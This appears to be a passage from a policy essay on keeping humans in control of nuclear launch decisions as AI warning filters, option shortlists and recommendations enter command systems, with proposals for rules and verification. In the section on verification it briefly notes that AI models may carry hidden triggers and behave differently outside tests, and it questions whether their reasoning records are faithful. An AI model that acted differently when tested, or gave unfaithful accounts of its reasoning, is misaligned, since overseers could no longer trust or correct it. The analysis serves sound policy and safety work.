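A system that launched nuclear weapons with no human able to stop it would break every nuclear commitment in the table. The countdown is a harder case because an officer can veto the launch. The American wording rules it out, since the Pentagon has defined "in the loop" as requiring an operator to select and authorise each target, while someone who can only stop an automated action is "on the loop". Bessent's second sentence rules it out for major actions, because a system that acts unless someone intervenes is autonomous. But a government could argue that a veto is a form of "control", and that an officer who considered the launch and let it proceed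 played a "decisive role". China's wording leaves even more room for the countdown, because if the leader approved it in advance, the launch was not unauthorised and the leader can still take ultimate responsibility.

Whether a commitment applies to the filter depends on which decisions it covers. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and discarding an alert is an earlier step. The American promise covers informing the President, so it could forbid a filter whose rejections nobody reviews. But an officer who watches the filter work and never opens a discarded alert might be enough to satisfy it. Bessent's first sentence, read literally, requires human involvement whenever software drops an alert, because that is a military decision too, but his third sentence does not require this.

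Whether a prohibition covers an AI that shortlists options or marks one of them depends on how much of the choice must remain with the leader. A leader who picks one of five options, or approves the marked one, is certainly involved. Whether that leader is in control depends on whether control means the power to refuse or actual influence on the outcome, and no government has said which it means. Russia's wording suggests influence, but finding out whether a leader had any would take an experiment, such as moving the mark to another option in an exercise.

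### Why a rival can't tell

Suppose one government gives its leader 12 minutes, two separate sources of warning, and a wide choice of responses, while another gives its leader 90 seconds and a single marked option. Both can truthfully say that a human decides, and both can invite foreign officers to watch a drill in which the leader hears a briefing and gives an order. Even a government whose system acts automatically when a countdown ends can seat an officer at a console with a button for approving early. The visitors would see a person at a console in every case, so if they arrived thinking there was an even chance of real deliberation, they should leave with about the same odds.

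The software, the logs, the rules for discarding alerts, and the times from past drills would settle the question, but governments have good reasons to keep them secret. A rival could disguise an attack as a signal it knows the filter ignores, or, if it knows the leader always takes ten minutes to decide, plan an attack that arrives sooner.

The uncertainty also affects how governments organise their own decisions. Suppose each of two rivals chooses a slow procedure with real deliberation or a fast one that relies on the software. A government values the outcome at 10 if both are slow, 8 if it alone is fast, 4 if both are fast, and 0 if it alone is slow. If *q* is the chance that the rival is slow, the slow procedure is better only if

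10*q* > 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3.

Both governments would prefer that both deliberate. But a government that has seen only a staged drill and puts *q* at one half will choose the fast procedure, and its rival will reason the same way.

Better inspection could raise *q*, and so could anything that makes it less dangerous to be the slow one. If a country keeps many of its missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, being slow alone might be worth 3 instead of 0. The slow procedure is then better whenever *q* is above one third, so the same government with the same doubts about its rival will choose to deliberate. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how forces that can survive an attack could protect human judgement even when nobody can check a rival's procedures. Kimball similarly wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

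### Where governments could write rules on advice

Governments that want rules for decision-support systems could add the subject to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, negotiate it separately, or raise it in the wider discussions of military AI.

The Geneva talks already have experts and a draft, but the draft centers on weapons that act without a person, and with decision support a person always takes the final step. To cover decision support, diplomats would have to rewrite the definition that the rest of the draft depends on, and a government that objected to the addition could block the rules on weapons too.

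A separate negotiation would not put the weapons draft at risk, and it could begin with more suitable questions, such as who reviews the options that software discards. However, the same product can advise in one mode and attack in another, as the Patriot missile system does, so two sets of rules would need to state clearly how they apply to systems that switch between modes. Few governments may want to start another long negotiation.

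The wider discussions include summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Kimball says they have done important work but cover too many subjects to deal with the nuclear problem and lack American, Russian and Chinese support. The United States has its own voluntary declaration on military AI. The original 2023 draft promised human control over nuclear use, but the published version omits that promise.

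For nuclear decisions, the new channel between the United States and China is probably a better place to start than any of these. Only two governments have to agree, and they can discuss details that they would never share with 100 others. The channel leaves out Russia, however, which has one of the two largest arsenals.

### Extending the Pentagon's rules

The pending update of Directive 3000.09 is a nearer opportunity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. CSIS would go further and count software as an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets by directing drones or missiles. This is sensible because the command software, rather than the drone, may choose the target. But CSIS keeps the condition that no operator intervenes, so software that needs an operator's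 click to proceed would still fall outside the rule, even if the operator gives the decision little thought.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rules that cover decision support directly. For each engagement, the military would name one accountable person in the chain of command. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. The military would keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare.

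The review duty is the most important of these and requires the most staff time. If each target needs four 15-minute reviews, 1,000 targets a day would keep about 42 teams busy around the clock. The duty also covers only the targets the software generates, so the Pentagon would have to add a duty to sample the ones it discards.

A record of the model's reasoning helps investigators only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The memo therefore recommends that the Pentagon buy systems that produce faithful records, though a buyer may find it hard to test whether the records are faithful.

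A directive binds only the Pentagon, and a later defence secretary can rewrite it, so a law would last longer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a new framework in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI in general.

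The ban in the Senate draft has the same weakness as the Lima statement, because software could still choose what the President sees. A separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would address this much more directly by forbidding the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, which would keep software from selecting the targets on the President's shortlist. The committee left this ban out.

The main objection to such a ban is that computers already do much of the arithmetic in war planning. A rule would have to distinguish a program that calculates a blast radius from one that proposes which city or base to hit. People would also take longer to prepare the options, and might overlook a plan that killed fewer civilians. For plans that staff prepare in peacetime, the extra weeks matter little. Kimball would also forbid software from choosing new nuclear targets during a war, when the delay would matter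 more but a rushed mistake would be harder to catch.

### Confirmation, waiting and time

Governments could require certain steps before anyone gives an order, rather than banning a kind of software. Three such requirements would each fix a different part of the process.

A duty of independent confirmation mainly addresses the filter. For instance, it could allow a leader to order a launch on warning only if two kinds of sensor that share no software both report an attack. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both, such as the training tape of 1979, they will be wrong together about once in 27 years. The duty is worth little unless somebody looks for shared causes. It also has a military drawback, because an enemy could prevent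 confirmation by destroying one of the sensors. The rule could allow for that by treating a confirmed nuclear explosion as sufficient.

A duty to show the option of waiting would fix a shortlist that leaves it out. If a screen lists only five strikes, refusing all of them may feel like doing nothing while missiles approach. The screen could show a sixth option with its consequences, such as "wait ten minutes: up to 300 land-based missiles lost, 200 missiles at sea unaffected". In the agenda-setter model, a better fallback protects the chooser, and a leader has a better fallback after seeing that the country could still retaliate. Software could still make waiting look reckless, so staff should write the description in advance and have people outside the planning team check it. A government could announce this duty, since an enemy would gain nothing from knowing that waiting is always listed.

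A minimum time for deliberation addresses the marked recommendation and rules out a short countdown. Suppose missiles will land in 20 minutes, processing the warning takes five, and sending the order takes another five. A minimum of eight minutes fits into the remaining ten. If a submarine fires from nearby and its missiles arrive in 12 minutes, only two minutes remain for deliberation, so the minimum makes it impossible to launch before they land. Some people would welcome this because it prevents a launch on a false alarm, but a military that relies on launching early would not accept it.

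The objection to a minimum decision time is much weaker when a leader is considering using nuclear weapons first. No missiles are on their way, so requiring several hours would do little harm. Governments could start with a minimum for these decisions. It wouldn't make leaders think, but they need time to call another expert or ask for a missing option.

### A limit on the chance of an accident

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose setting a limit on risk instead of prescribing steps. They take the idea from the US nuclear power regulator, which in 1986 set a goal of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation and let operators choose how to meet it. They suggest that states keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in ten million per year, whatever mixture of people and software those states use.

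To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, which follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose a warning system invents a threat ten times a year. Other systems miss one such error in 100, officers miss one in 50 of those, and the leader orders a launch on one in 1,000 of the warnings that remain. The annual risk is

10 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/500,000,

which is 20 times the limit. Now suppose the officers check the warning with the same software that failed to catch it, and miss half of the errors instead of one in 50. The risk rises to one in 20,000 per year. A human is in the loop in both cases, but the second arrangement is 25 times as dangerous. A promise of human control cannot express that difference, and a numerical limit can.

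Nobody can confirm such a small risk by experience. Even 30 million years without an accident would only just support a claim that the risk is below one in ten million, at 95% confidence. The estimate has to come from a model, and the weakest part of that model is its prediction of how frightened people behave. Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may be impossible, but think discovering this would be useful because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

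A limit on accidents also does not reserve the decision for humans, because a fully automatic system could meet the limit if it were reliable enough. People who have moral reasons, and not only safety reasons, for wanting a human to decide would still need a rule that requires it.

### The case for a narrow rule

These additions make agreement harder, and there is a good case for keeping the rule simple. A general, a voter and a foreign intelligence service can all understand "Software must not launch nuclear weapons." Seven nuclear-armed states have said something close to it. It also remained American policy under the Trump administration, which replaced Biden's broader policy on AI in national security. Rivals can accept the rule because neither side has to give up its warning software or reveal how it works.

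A rule against all four arrangements would also be a mistake, because it would ban much of what helps leaders avoid a bad nuclear decision. A good filter keeps false alarms from reaching a frightened leader, and a recommendation can point to a response that kills fewer people.

Even a weak human check is valuable when one refusal is enough to stop a launch. If leaders approved nine out of ten launches that software wrongly recommended, requiring their approval would still prevent the tenth, which an automatic system would carry out. Real leaders would probably refuse more often than people in experiments do, because the consequences of agreeing are much worse.

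Critics reply that the rule may do harm by reassuring people. Kimball calls the rule necessary but insufficient, and Saltini and Pan write that such commitments can create a false sense of security. A government might announce that humans are in control and feel no need to ask how its leader's options were produced. That danger is real, but it comes mostly from overstating what the rule does. Governments could call the rule a ban on automatic launch and stop presenting it as proof that a human decides.

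They could also improve it by adopting the phrase from the American defence act. If a launch requires a positive human action, a countdown is clearly forbidden, and nobody has to argue about whether a veto amounts to control. No state would have to reveal secrets or give up anything it publicly says it wants.

### What each side could check

Kimball thinks outsiders could verify a freeze on missile launchers fairly easily because satellites can count them, but satellites can't show whether a launch order needs a human action. Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. Inspecting the software might not be enough, even if a government allowed it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of models that behave normally in tests but behave differently when a particular trigger appears, and research suggests that such behaviour can survive safety measures. A government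 might therefore be honestly mistaken about its own system.

Some physical arrangements are easier to show, such as Kimball's proposal to keep the software that assists early warning disconnected from the authority to launch. A host could let visitors trace the cables and watch an officer carry a message from the warning system to the launch system. The host could reconnect the systems after the visitors leave, but it would need technicians, and any of them might disclose it. The inspection would therefore provide some evidence against a countdown, but none about a shortlist, which can reach the leader on paper.

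Written policies offer another kind of evidence. The UN resolution asks states to publish theirs, and Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A government can lie in a report, but a specific lie is easier to expose than a vague one. A single leaked screen could disprove the statement "the leader's menu always includes waiting", while a promise of human control is almost impossible to contradict.

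Domestic overseers can see more than foreigners can. If Congress passed the Senate committee's draft, American officials would have to keep records of how systems select targets, and legislators with access to classified information could read them. This oversight depends on staff and money, and the Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The oversight would also help American legislators more than it would reassure Beijing, and China has no independent legislature that could give Washington similar assurance.

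Rivals could learn more after a false alarm than in quiet times. Each government could regularly give the other a digital fingerprint of its sealed logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. After an alarm that worried both sides, they could use the new channel to release the few pages for that hour. The fingerprint would show that nobody had since rewritten those pages, but not that they were accurate to begin with. The pages could show when the alert arrived, which sources the leader had, which options were on the screen and how many minutes the leader took to decide to wait.
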